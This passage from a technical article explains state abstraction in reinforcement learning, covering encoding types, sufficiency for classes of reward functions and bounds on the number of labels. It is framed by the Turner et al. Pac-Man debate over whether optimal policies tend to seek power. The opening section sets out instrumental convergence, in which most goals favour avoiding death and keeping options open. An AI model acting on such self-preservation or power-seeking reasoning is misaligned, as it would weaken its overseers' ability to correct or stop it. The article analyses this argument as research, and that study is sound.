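# Reward functions that distinguish very many states, and whether a fixed state encoding can support optimal policies

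## The question and the Pac-Man example it came from

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns to act in an environment by collecting numerical rewards. The agent rarely has access to everything in that environment. It works from a state encoding, a fixed rule that turns each situation into a label such as a camera image or a game screen, and it has to treat situations with the same label alike. The theory of state abstraction is about when this reduces the reward the agent can earn, which depends on what is rewarded. If a game screen leaves out the colour of the walls, an agent that earns points for eating pellets loses nothing, but one that earns points for standing next to blue walls may lose many points.

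A 2021 dispute about the video game Pac-Man raised an extreme version of the problem, in which the reward function distinguishes a vast number of outcomes that a person would call the same. Pac-Man eats pellets in a maze and dies when a ghost catches him. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) kept the rules of the game, dropped its score, and asked what the best play would be as the reward function varied. In their example, a ghost is just to Pac-Man's left. If he goes left, the game ends, and he stays forever in a state that shows the final position on the board. If he goes the other way, he can still reach thousands of outcomes, including later deaths with different final positions. For most reward functions, the best outcome is in that larger group, so an optimal player avoids the ghost, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like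 the real score. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide range of goals give reason for the same kinds of action, such as staying alive.

The argument depends on how many endings lie on each side, and critics objected that this number depends on how one draws the diagram. If death were really a million similar endings rather than one, most reward functions would assign their highest reward to one of the deaths, and optimal play would tend towards the ghost. Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, answered this objection in a post titled *MDPs are not subjective* (2021). The post also appeared as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, where Turner names one of the critics, a commenter who writes as ofer. In ofer's example, a student describes every action in a blog that no one reads. If the modeller includes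 the blog's text in the state, no two courses of action lead to the same state, and the diagram becomes an evenly branching tree in which no state offers more control over the future than any other.

Turner writes that he used to agree with the objection. He now answers that counting the red ghost's game-over state as "5 googolplex different terminal states" is a factual claim about the agent's encoding. It also implies that someone could, in theory, specify reward functions that distinguish 5 googolplex variants of that ending. Turner grants that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because dying would give the agent so many choices. But he calls the claim "both falsifiable and false".

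A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol of zeros. A screen with 100,000 pixels and 256 colours per pixel can show about 10^240,824 different pictures. A screen with the same colours would need about 4 × 10^99 pixels to show a googolplex of them. Turner's googolplex is a deliberate exaggeration, and the objection works just as well with the million.

### A game with four states

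Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), cut Pac-Man's outcomes down to three: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. With a starting position added, the whole game fits into a drawing of four circles labelled *start*, *game over*, *cherry* and *apple*. Pac-Man has two actions, left and right. From *start*, left leads to *game over* and right leads to *cherry*. At *cherry*, left keeps him where he is and right takes him on to *apple*. At *game over* and at *apple*, both arrows loop back to the circle they came from. (Turner and Tadepalli make the cherry a final stop as well. Letting him walk on from it brings out the role of time.)

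The drawing shows most of a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Markov decision process* (Cafiero, 2026) describes an MDP as a framework for decisions whose outcomes are partly random and partly under the decision-maker's control. It consists of states (the circles), actions, transition probabilities (the arrows) and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

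Removing the reward function from an MDP leaves a rewardless MDP, which Turner and colleagues define as a triple ⟨S, A, T⟩. Here S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, and T gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. In the Pac-Man drawing, all these probabilities are 0 or 1. A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state s, and the agent receives R(s) at each step it spends in s. Defining the reward function separately lets one vary the goal while keeping the game fixed.

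A state is terminal if every action leads back to it with certainty. *Game over* and *apple* are terminal. *Cherry* is not, because Pac-Man can leave it, but he can also stay there forever. The drawing therefore has three states where he can stay forever.

A policy is a rule that names an action for each state. Only two of the choices in a policy for this game have any effect, the one at *start* and the one at *cherry*, because nothing Pac-Man does in a terminal state changes anything. To compare policies one needs to know how much later rewards count against earlier ones, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, settles that. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t times its face value, so a policy that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the value

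R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

When outcomes are random, the value is the expected sum. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Every reward function on a finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and many have several.

Suppose *game over* gives a reward of 5 per step, *cherry* gives 0 and *apple* gives 10. Leave out the reward at *start*, since Pac-Man collects it either way. At γ = 0.9, walking into the ghost is worth 45 and walking past the cherry to the apple is worth 81. At γ = 0.3 the values are about 2.1 and 1.3, so the optimal policy is to walk into the ghost. The switch comes at γ = ½, below which the apple's larger reward is discounted too heavily to make up for the step at the cherry with no reward.

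As γ approaches 1, the agent stops favoring earlier rewards over later ones, and only the long-run average reward per step matters. Rewards collected on the way to a resting place don't affect this average, because there are finitely many of them and the future is infinite. Pac-Man therefore goes to whichever of his three resting places has the highest reward. Turner and colleagues prove their Pac-Man result for policies that are optimal in this sense, which is why the result depends so much on where he ends up.

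The simplest way to give "most reward functions" a meaning is to draw the rewards at random. Rewards are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each state's reward is a separate draw from the same distribution, for instance a random number between 0 and 1. With such rewards, each of the three resting places is equally likely to have the highest reward. Under average reward, going left is then optimal with probability 1/3 and going right with probability 2/3. Turner and colleagues call this probability the action's optimality probability. It depends on the discount rate γ. When γ is close to 0, Pac-Man compares only the two states he can reach in one step, *game over* and *cherry*, so each action is optimal with probability 1/2.

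Turner and Tadepalli do not assume IID rewards in their main theorems. They take any reward function, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and compare how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. In their example, the values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to death, the cherry and the apple in six ways. Death receives the 10 in two of them, and in the other four the best outcome requires Pac-Man to stay alive.

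All of this describes optimal policies, and a trained program may not have one. In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues added a footnote about a further assumption, that the reward function reasonably describes the trained agent's goals. They consider this roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and untrue in others.

### Where the states come from

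The storyteller chose the four circles above, and the critics complain that such choices decide the result. Turner replies that for an actual agent, the circles come from its interface with the world. Engineers who train a policy build a function that takes in an observation and puts out an action, or a probability for each action. To do so, they must fix a state encoding, such as the set of all camera images or all Pac-Man screens, and an action encoding, such as the numbers 1 to 10, which go to a robot's motors or to the computer that runs the game.

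Suppose that what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees and does now. Then the labels behave as the states of an MDP, and the two encodings, together with the part of the world that the agent interacts with, determine that MDP completely. An encoding that showed Pac-Man but hid the ghosts would violate this condition, because his chance of dying on the next step would depend on where the ghosts were last heading, which the current picture would not show. Turner thinks his point also holds for environments that the agent can only partly see, but he makes the argument for the fully observable case. He also leaves out rare events such as a gamma ray striking the computer, which he does not think are worth modelling over the time that training takes.

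On this account, the number of game-over states equals the number of game-over labels. Two deaths that produce the same screen are one state, so a reward function defined over screens cannot assign them different rewards. His critics later disputed whether the choice of encoding reintroduces the subjectivity.

### Two questions

In Turner's account one set of states does two jobs. It is what the agent sees, and it is also what the reward function attaches numbers to. These can come apart in practice, because a designer can compute rewards from variables inside the game that never reach the agent's screen. Once they do, the Pac-Man dispute contains two separate questions:

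- Can an agent with a fixed encoding represent optimal behaviour for every reward function in a rich class? That is, for each of those reward functions, is there an optimal policy that reads only the labels?
- What do optimal policies do if rewards separate endings that look almost identical?

Finer rewards can change the best behaviour without preventing an agent with a coarse view from acting optimally, as a small change to the four-state game shows. The modified game replaces *game over* with eight variants that differ by a single pixel, and gives Pac-Man eight actions at *start* for walking into the ghost, each leading to its own variant. The environment now has eleven states. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution and Pac-Man maximises average reward, dying is optimal with probability 8/10, up from 1/3, because eight of the ten states where he can end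 up are deaths.

Meanwhile leave the agent's encoding as it was, with four labels, so that all eight deaths look the same to it. The agent has lost nothing. Its only decisions that matter come at *start* and at *cherry*, and each of these still has a label of its own. If the fifth variant of death pays best, the optimal policy is to take the fifth way into the ghost, and after that it makes no difference what the agent can or cannot see. The same reasoning works for every reward function on the eleven states. So the finer rewards have turned optimal behaviour around, and the old encoding can still express it. (Learning it is another matter. A method that stored a single value for the label *game over* would average the eight deaths together and might never find the best one.)

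With 5 googolplex variants instead of eight, the four labels would still be enough if Pac-Man had a separate action for each death. But a player with a four-way joystick would need a sequence of at least 1.7 × 10^100 moves to single out one death among 5 googolplex. The situations he passed through on the way would then affect what he should do next, so an encoding that merged them could well prevent him from following the optimal policy.

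## What it means for an encoding to support an optimal policy

In the Pac-Man game with eight deaths, an agent with four labels could follow an optimal policy for any reward function, although a learner that kept a single value for *game over* might never find it. Whether an encoding "supports" optimal behaviour therefore depends on what one asks of it. Papers on state abstraction ask for at least four different things:

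- An optimal policy is a function of the label. Some optimal policy takes the same action in all the states that share a label.
- The optimal action values are a function of the label. Each action is worth the same in any two merged states, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards.
- The rewards and transitions are a function of the label. The current label and action are enough to give the reward and the probability of each next label.
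- A standard learning algorithm that receives only labels arrives at an optimal policy.

David Abel's doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), writes the encoding as a function φ that gives each state s a label φ(s). An agent with a policy π over labels acts in the real environment according to π(φ(s)). The thesis mostly studies whether a good policy of this form exists. An agent that sees only labels cannot learn a good policy unless one exists, but the existence of one does not guarantee that the agent will learn it.

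### Two endings with one label

A game with three states shows that the four requirements are different. The agent starts in state s, which gives no reward. Going left takes it to a final state t₁, where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever, and going right takes it to a final state t₂, where the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.9, the value of t₁ is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the value of t₂ is 0. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally from then on, so Q*(s, left) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Q*(s, right) = 0.

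If both endings get the label *over*, the agent can still follow the policy "go left at s", because s keeps its own label. The agent can therefore still earn the full 9, so the encoding passes the first test.

It fails the second, because *over* covers one state worth 10 and another worth 0. This matters to Q-learning, the textbook algorithm for learning action values. Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each label and action. After each step it moves the number for the action just taken towards the target

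r + γ max Q(next label, a′),

where r is the reward received and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The second term comes from the table itself, so the algorithm corrects one estimate with the help of another, which is known as bootstrapping.

Let v be the table's current value for *over*. A step in t₁ gives the target 1 + 0.9v, and a step in t₂ gives 0.9v. If a share w of these updates comes from t₁, the entry settles where v = w + 0.9v, so v = 10w. (The trainer has to restart the game from time to time, or the agent would stay in the first ending it reached.) At s, both actions lead to the label *over*, so both have the target 0.9v. With w = ½, the table gives left and right the same value, 4.5, although one action is actually worth 9 and the other 0. Visiting t₁ more often raises both estimates equally.

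A small bonus turns the tie into a definite mistake. Suppose each ending has a corridor in front of it with its own label, and the right-hand corridor gives a reward of 0.1 once. The best policy still goes left, which is now worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 from s, while going right is worth 0.09. In the learner's table, however, left is worth 0.81v and right is worth 0.09 + 0.81v. Right has the higher value whatever v is, so the learner goes right and loses about 99% of the reward it could have had.

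Many programs give the reward for a state on arrival, together with the move that led there. With this timing, the learner in the game without corridors would receive 1 for going left and 0 for going right, which breaks the tie correctly. But it would still count only the first of the endless series of rewards that follow from going left, so a one-off bonus of more than 1 for going right would mislead it again.

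An algorithm that doesn't bootstrap can avoid the problem. If it tries each policy several times and adds up the rewards it actually receives before the restart, it will find that only going left earns reward. Walsh, Li and Littman likewise note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that policy search, which compares policies directly, may still be effective with encodings that make Q-learning fail.

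So far the learner has seen only the label *over*, but its rewards have depended on the true endings. If the designer instead computes the reward from the label, no reward function can assign t₁ a higher reward than t₂, as with Turner's game-over screens. The tie at s is then correct because no better policy exists.

### Two rooms with swapped levers

Merging states can also make the optimal policy impossible to express. Suppose rooms A and B each have a left lever and a right lever. In A, the left lever leads to a prize that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the right lever leads to an ending that gives no reward. In B, the levers are swapped. The two outcomes have separate labels this time, but both rooms have the label *room*.

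A policy over labels has to treat rooms A and B alike. At γ = 0.9, a policy that always pulls the left lever earns 9 in A and 0 in B, and one that tosses a coin earns 4.5 on average in each. With the rooms merged, no algorithm or amount of training can produce a policy that earns 9 in both.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, give a four-state example of the same kind. Only one state gives a reward, and two of the others require different actions to reach it. When they merged those two states and ran value iteration, a standard planning method, the resulting policy earned 0.5, while the optimal policy earns 1.0.

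How much value the agent loses when the states are merged depends on the rest of the game. Suppose a wrong lever just leaves the agent in the room. An agent that chooses a lever by coin toss at every step will then eventually reach the prize. Its value v satisfies v = 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½v), so v is about 8.2 in either room, not far below the optimal 9. An agent that always pulls the left lever still gets 9 in A, but in B it pulls the wrong lever forever and never reaches the prize. With merged states, a random policy can do better than every deterministic one, which never happens in an MDP whose states the agent can tell apart.

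The reward lost to the encoding also depends on where the agent starts. To the version in which a wrong lever ends the game, we can add a hall from which the agent chooses a room. The agent can walk into A and pull the left lever. This policy depends only on labels, and no policy does better from the hall. It would pull the wrong lever in B, but the agent never goes there. So the encoding supports a policy that is optimal from the hall, but not one that is optimal at every state.

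Abel's thesis uses the weaker standard when it measures what an encoding costs. It draws the starting state s₀ from a fixed distribution and defines the loss as the smallest achievable value of

E[V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀)],

where V* is the optimal value of a state, V^π is its value under the policy π, and π ranges over all policies that read labels. States that the best such policy never reaches don't count. The definition of an optimal policy given earlier in terms of every state is stricter, and it is the safer one if the agent may be knocked off course. If one attempt in ten to enter A lands the agent in B, the policy "go to A and pull left" is worth 7.29 from the hall, while an agent that could tell the rooms apart would get 8.1.

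An agent that remembered which door it had used could tell which room it was in. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, allows for this by defining the encoding on the whole history of observations, rewards and actions, so that "room, entered from the left" and "room, entered from the right" can be two labels. He also mentions that permuting the actions can relax the requirement that merged situations share an optimal action. If action 1 pulled the left lever in A and the right lever in B, it would be optimal in both rooms, but the machinery that carries out action 1 would then need information about which room the agent was in. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, also change the actions, by combining encodings with options, which are courses of action that the agent selects as a unit. They give combinations that are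 guaranteed to keep near-optimal policies representable.

### Five types of encoding

Before 2006, researchers had proposed many separate rules for when to merge states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted them into five types. Each type is a condition that two states s₁ and s₂ must meet if they are to share a label. From the finest to the coarsest, they are:

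- φ_model: for every action a, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and for every action a and block B, T(s₁, a, B) = T(s₂, a, B). Here T(s, a, B) is the probability that action a takes the agent from s into B. (In the games above, the reward depends only on the state, so the first part says R(s₁) = R(s₂).)
- φ_Qπ: for every action a and every policy π, Q^π(s₁, a) = Q^π(s₂, a), where Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and following π afterwards.
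- φ_Q*: for every action a, Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a).
- φ_a*: the same action is optimal in s₁ and s₂, and V*(s₁) = V*(s₂).
- φ_π*: the same action is optimal in s₁ and s₂.

Li and colleagues proved that an encoding of any type on the list also belongs to every type below it. Each step down the list allows an encoding to merge more states. Of the four requirements listed at the start, the first corresponds to φ_π*, the second to φ_Q* and the third to φ_model.

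Abel's thesis illustrates the easiest case with a wide corridor. The agent has to reach the far end and can step up, down, left or right. Its sideways position doesn't affect how far it has to go, so an encoding can keep only the distance along the corridor, which reduces a grid of N × M positions to M labels.

In less tidy environments, the types allow different states to be merged. Suppose that one room gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, while another gives nothing immediately and 1/γ one step later, and that the agent's choices affect neither reward. Every policy gives the two rooms the same value, so φ_Qπ allows them to be merged, but φ_model does not, because their immediate rewards differ. A third room might lead to a place where a careless agent can lose all later reward. If an optimal agent would lose nothing there, this room can still have the same optimal values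 as a safe one. φ_Q* then allows the two to be merged, but φ_Qπ does not, because some policies give them different values.

For the ordering to hold, "every policy" in φ_Qπ has to mean every policy that treats merged states alike. Two states can have identical models but lead to different successors that the encoding merges. A policy that acted well in one successor and badly in the other would give the original two states different values. Hutter includes this restriction explicitly when he proves that a model-preserving encoding gives the right value for a fixed policy.

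φ_model has another peculiarity. It compares the probabilities of moving into whole blocks, so whether two states may share a label depends on which other states already do. Jong and Stone, who proposed the φ_π* condition under the name "policy irrelevance", list this as a drawback of the older approach, along with its need for the true model of the environment. Their own condition looks only at the optimal actions in the two states, although one has to have learned a policy before applying it.

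φ_a* merges two states only if they have the same value and the same optimal action. Rooms A and B both have value 9 but require different levers, so an encoding that merged states by value alone would merge the rooms and lose the optimal policy. Every action is optimal at the endings t₁ and t₂, but their values are 10 and 0. An encoding that merged states by optimal action alone would merge these endings and leave Q-learning with tied action values.

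### What planning and learning do with each type

Walsh and colleagues restate the main results of the 2006 paper. The first concerns planning, in which the rules of the game are known and the task is to compute a policy. To plan with labels, one needs a smaller MDP whose states are the labels. One builds it by choosing weights w(s) that add up to 1 within each block, and averaging:

R_φ(B, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a) and T_φ(B, a, B′) = Σ w(s) T(s, a, B′),

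with both sums over the states s in B. An optimal policy for this smaller MDP is also optimal in the original environment if the encoding is of type φ_model, φ_Qπ, φ_Q* or φ_a*. With φ_π* there are cases where it is not.

The reason is easiest to see for φ_Q*. In the original environment, the optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Average both sides over the states in a block. The left side does not change, because all the states in the block have the same Q*. On the right, V*(s′) depends only on the label of s′, so the average is R_φ(B, a) + γ Σ T_φ(B, a, B′) V*(B′), summed over blocks. This is the Bellman equation of the smaller MDP, and that equation has only one solution. The smaller MDP therefore has the true optimal values, whatever weights one chose.

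The argument does not require merged states to have the same true transition probabilities into the next block. Hutter shows that, even when the sequence of labels does not behave like an MDP, solving the averaged MDP gives an optimal policy as long as the optimal values can be written as a function of the label. He suggests this may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work outside them.

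With φ_a*, averaging over a block distorts some of the values but still ranks the optimal action highest. The optimal action is worth V* in every state of the block, so its average is V*. A worse action is worth less than V* in each state, by different amounts, so its average is less than V*. With φ_π*, the states of a block can have different V*, and when they do, a single number for the block can't replace V*(s′). Averaging still assigns them one, which is why t₁ and t₂ both had the value 10w.

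Hutter gives an example with two states in which the same action is optimal in both, but a different action is optimal once the states are merged. In state 0, the reward is 1/6 for action α and 0 for action β. In state 1, it is 1 for α and ½ for β. After α the agent is always in state 0, and after β it is in either state with equal probability. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so α is better in both states. The merged problem averages each action's reward over the two states, weighted by how often the agent would be in each state if it always took that action. An agent that always takes α is always in state 0, so its average reward is 1/6. An agent that always takes β spends half its time in each state, so its average reward is ¼, and β is therefore optimal in the merged problem. The same reversal occurs with these numbers for every γ below 2/5, and Hutter reports that other examples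 cover every γ below 1.

In this example the weights depend on the action, unlike the single set w(s) above. With a single set and γ = 0, α would be chosen because it gives more reward in each state. In the game with corridors in front of the endings, the failure occurs with any weights.

Abel's thesis contains two statements about φ_π* that seem to conflict. A table lists this type of encoding as having zero loss of value, but a theorem taken from Li and colleagues states that such encodings do not always preserve the optimal policy. Both are true because the table describes the best policy that reads labels, while the theorem is about the policy found by solving the averaged MDP, which can be worse.

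The results for Q-learning are similar. According to Walsh and colleagues, Q-learning converges to values that give an optimal policy if the encoding is of type φ_model, φ_Qπ or φ_Q*. With φ_a*, the values may not converge, because merged states can differ in how bad a worse action is. Their average then depends on the mix of states that the agent visits, which changes as the agent learns. If the agent's behaviour is fixed during training, the values do converge. Whether or not they converge, choosing the action with the highest value is optimal. With φ_π*, Q-learning can converge to values that are highest for the wrong action, as in the example of the merged endings with their corridors.

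These results assume unlimited training. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention*, a 2019 robotics paper, restates the conditions for φ_Q*, which are that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often and that the step sizes of the updates must shrink at a suitable rate. The paper argues that its own encoding of a robot's surroundings is a φ_Q* encoding. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) describes a later proof that Q-learning also converges to the optimum when the encoding merges whole histories, again provided that merged histories have the same optimal action values. Separate bounds apply to the loss when those values are only nearly equal.

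φ_Q* is safe and φ_π* is not, but the coarser types can need fewer abstract states, as a small grid world from Walsh and colleagues shows. A state consists of the agent's coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter, and the colour and the counter can each take d values. One action raises the counter, with a penalty of 1. Another raises the colour, with a penalty of 1 plus the current colour. φ_Q* has to keep X, Y and the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour affects one of the action values, even though changing it is never worthwhile. φ_a* keeps only X and Y, and φ_π* keeps only X. The number of states grows in proportion to d² in the full game and to d under φ_Q*, but does not grow with d under φ_a* or φ_π*. However, planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy. Walsh and colleagues conclude that φ_a* gives the smallest models with which optimal planning is guaranteed.

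### Sufficiency for a class of reward functions

All five types refer to a single reward function, either directly or through the values it produces. An agent that may face many tasks needs an encoding that works for each of them. Rakelly and colleagues therefore define sufficiency relative to a set of reward functions, written 𝓡. An encoding φ is π*-sufficient with respect to 𝓡 if, for every reward function r in 𝓡,

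φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π*_r(s₁) = π*_r(s₂),

where π*_r is the optimal policy for r. It is Q*-sufficient with respect to 𝓡 if, for every r in 𝓡 and every action a,

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q*_r(s₁, a) = Q*_r(s₂, a).

Plainer names for the two properties are policy-sufficient and value-sufficient. If 𝓡 contains only one reward function, they reduce to φ_π* and φ_Q*. Rakelly and colleagues also cover encodings that assign labels at random. Such an encoding merges two states if it gives them the same probabilities over labels.

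Value-sufficiency implies policy-sufficiency, because the action values determine which actions are optimal. The converse is false, as the two endings show. Unlike policy-sufficiency, value-sufficiency guarantees that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, though Rakelly and colleagues note that this may not happen in a reasonable time. They use the definitions to check which training objectives produce sufficient encodings, and find that some popular ones do not. Their example of an insufficient encoding is a self-driving car's representation that leaves out the colour of the traffic light.

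The definition of policy-sufficiency refers to "the" optimal policy, but many reward functions have several. Suppose that actions a and b are optimal in one state, b and c in another, and a and c in a third. Any two of these states share an optimal action, but no action is optimal in all three, so an encoding that gave them all the same label would rule out optimal behaviour. To avoid this, one has to pick a single optimal policy for each reward function and compare the states under that policy. At the two endings, where every action is optimal, one can pick the same action for both. Value-sufficiency avoids the problem because states with equal action values have the same set of optimal actions.

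Since the condition has to hold for every r in 𝓡, adding reward functions to the class can only rule out mergers. For example, if every reward function in 𝓡 gives both endings the same reward, the choice of lever doesn't matter, and the rooms with swapped levers can share a label. Adding a single reward function that gives one ending a higher reward makes that merger insufficient.

How this applies to Turner's account of Pac-Man also depends on which reward functions the class contains. In that account, the labels behave as the states of an MDP, and rewards are assigned to labels. States with the same label therefore have the same reward and the same probabilities of leading to each label, which is the φ_model condition. The encoding is therefore value-sufficient for every reward function on its labels, however many labels there are.

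This guarantee no longer holds when rewards depend on differences between states that share a label. The encoding that merges t₁ and t₂ is policy-sufficient for every reward function on s, t₁ and t₂, because the agent makes its only real choice at s. However, it is value-sufficient only for reward functions that give the same reward in t₁ and t₂.

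## Which distinctions a class of reward functions requires

A larger class of reward functions may allow fewer mergers and so require more labels. There are at least four ways to measure how large a class 𝓡 is:

- the number of reward functions in it
- the number of states that these functions tell apart, where two states count as different if some function in 𝓡 gives them different rewards
- the dimension of its linear span, which is the smallest number of reward functions whose weighted sums include every member of 𝓡
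- the number of different policies that are uniquely optimal for some member of 𝓡

Neither the number of reward functions in a class nor the number of states they distinguish is a good guide to how many labels an agent needs. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so the infinite class R, 2R, 3R, ... requires only one policy. A single function can give every state a different reward, but an agent that faces only that function needs no more labels than it has actions, because each state can be labeled with its best action.

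Counting policies does give a bound. A deterministic policy over K labels picks one of m actions for each label, so there are m^K such policies. Suppose that N different policies are each uniquely optimal for some function in 𝓡. An encoding that supports optimal behaviour for the whole class must be able to express all N of them, so m^K ≥ N, or

K ≥ log N / log m.

Allowing policies to choose actions at random doesn't weaken the bound. If choosing randomly between two actions is optimal, each action is also optimal by itself, so a uniquely optimal policy is deterministic. Policies that differ only where the action has no effect, such as in terminal states, count as the same policy.

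The bound can be low because it is logarithmic. If Pac-Man could use a four-way joystick to reach any one of a million deaths, the bound would be 10 labels. With 5 googolplex deaths, it would be 1.7 × 10^100 labels, the same as the minimum number of moves calculated earlier.

The number of labels needed can be much higher than the bound. In the rooms with swapped levers, a single reward function gives N = 1 and a bound of 0, yet the agent has to tell the rooms apart. The exact number can be found by listing, for each state, the action that each of the N policies takes there. Two states can share a label if and only if their lists are identical, so the smallest possible number of labels is the number of different lists, which is at most m^N. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) proves a related result, that one encoding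 is at least as fine as another exactly when it can express every policy that the other can.

### A tree with a million endings

Suppose an agent starts at the root of a tree and goes left or right 20 times. It arrives at one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 endings and stays there. Only the endings give rewards, and the class contains every reward function on them.

Each ending has exactly one route from the root and is the best ending for some reward function. The class therefore has 1,048,576 different best plans, and the bound is log 1,048,576 / log 2 = 20 labels. An encoding that records only how many turns the agent has made uses 20 labels for the decision points. The endings can reuse one of these labels because the agent's actions there don't matter. A policy over these labels is a list of 20 turns, and each list leads to a different ending. So 20 labels are enough for a policy to reach any ending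 from the root, even though the encoding merges up to 524,288 decision points under one label.

A table of the rewards, by contrast, needs 1,048,576 entries. If the rewards follow no pattern, you can be sure of the best ending only by looking at all of them. Q-learning on the 20 labels would not find the best ending, because states at the same depth can have very different values.

The tree also shows how far apart the four measures can be:

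| Rewards on the endings | Functions | Endings told apart | Dimension | Best plans from the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function with a different reward at each ending | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 |
| All positive multiples of that function | infinite | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 |
| Two features, with the endings around a circle | infinite | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| Twenty features, one per turn | infinite | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
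| All functions | infinite | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

In the class with two features, the endings are spaced evenly around a circle, and the ending at angle θ has reward w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ. The best ending is the one closest to the direction (w₁, w₂), so every ending is the best for some pair of weights. Two features are therefore enough to require a million plans. However, the best ending's reward exceeds the next best by only about 2 × 10^-11 if the vector of weights has length 1, so an agent that settled for nearly the best would need far fewer plans. In the class with twenty features, the k-th turn adds w_k to the reward if it goes left and subtracts w_k if it goes right.

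### When actions can slip

The 20 labels are enough when the agent starts at the root, because it always knows where its plan has taken it. Suppose instead that each move goes the wrong way with probability 1/10, and that the reward function gives an ending one point for each later turn in the same direction as the first. An agent that sees its position tries to repeat the direction of its first turn, and earns 19 × 0.9 = 17.1 points on average. An agent that sees only the depth can do no better than always trying to go left. Each later turn matches the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so this agent averages about 15.6 points.

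For the full class of reward functions, the encoding needs far more labels. Suppose each of the 1,048,575 decision points has an arrow pointing left or right, in any arrangement. One reward function gives each ending a point for every arrow followed on the route to it. Following the arrow is then always the best move, because it gives the better chance of a point now and the prospects afterwards are the same on both sides. Every arrangement of arrows is therefore uniquely optimal for some reward function. There are 2^1,048,575 arrangements, so the bound rises from 20 labels to 1,048,575, one for every decision point.

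The same count applies without slips if one requires the policy to be optimal from every state, including those the agent never reaches.

Even when the agent can slip, the 20 depth labels are still enough for some reward classes. If only one ending gives a reward, a wrong turn puts it out of reach, and the agent's later moves no longer matter. With the twenty features, the best move at turn k depends only on whether w_k is positive, however the agent got there. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how much the best next move varies with the agent's position. Both the reward class and the reliability of the actions affect this variation.

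### States with the same successors

Some states can be merged safely for every reward function on states. Suppose each action leads to each next state with the same probability from s₁ as from s₂. The sum over next states in the Bellman equation is then the same for both, so Q*(s₁, a) and Q*(s₂, a) differ by R(s₁) − R(s₂) for every action a. The same actions are therefore optimal in both states. An encoding that merges only such states is policy-sufficient for every reward function on states, provided the policy breaks ties the same way everywhere. It is also value-sufficient if Q* excludes the current state's reward.

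The converse is false. Two terminal states have different successors, because each leads only to itself. They can still share a label for every reward function, since all actions are equally good in both.

The proof also assumes that rewards don't depend on the action. In a quiz where the next question is random whatever the player answers, all questions have the same successors. But if the reward is for answering correctly, the player needs to see the question to know which answer to give. Rakelly and colleagues make the same exception, in a footnote, for their own result about predictive encodings.

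In *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) call states with identical successors "forward kinematically inseparable". Their full condition, kinematic inseparability, also requires that arriving in either state would lead one to the same conclusions about the previous state and action. They apply it to environments in which a few hidden states produce many observations, such as different camera images of the same room, and each observation comes from only one hidden state. Observations from the same hidden state are kinematically inseparable, so an encoding needs no more labels than there are hidden states, even if the number of possible images is infinite.

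Misra and colleagues prove that if two observations meet the backward condition, switching from one policy to another changes the probability of reaching each by the same factor. The agent can make both more likely but cannot favour one over the other. If a room produces one image 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, rewards of 0 and 10 respectively have the same effect on average as a reward of 2 for both. Likewise, if random noise determined which of a million variants of Pac-Man's death appeared, giving each variant its own reward would have the same effect on average as giving them all a single reward.

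HOMER, the algorithm in the same paper, learns these labels and uses them to explore. Misra and colleagues show that it can then find a near-optimal policy for any given reward function, but this policy takes the raw observations as input. Their guarantee covers exploration and doesn't imply that the labels are sufficient for control. In one test, HOMER consistently found a near-optimal policy, while random search had a 10^-100 probability of finding the best reward. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that HOMER works only with discrete labels and needs an upper limit on their number in advance.

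### Encodings learned before the task is chosen

In practice, a neural network often learns the encoding from recorded experience before anyone has specified a reward. The training objective then determines which differences between states the network keeps. Rakelly and colleagues studied three objectives based on mutual information, which measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With Z for the label and A for the action, they are:

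- forward information, I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), which is high if the current label and action predict the next label
- state-only information, I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t), which leaves out the action
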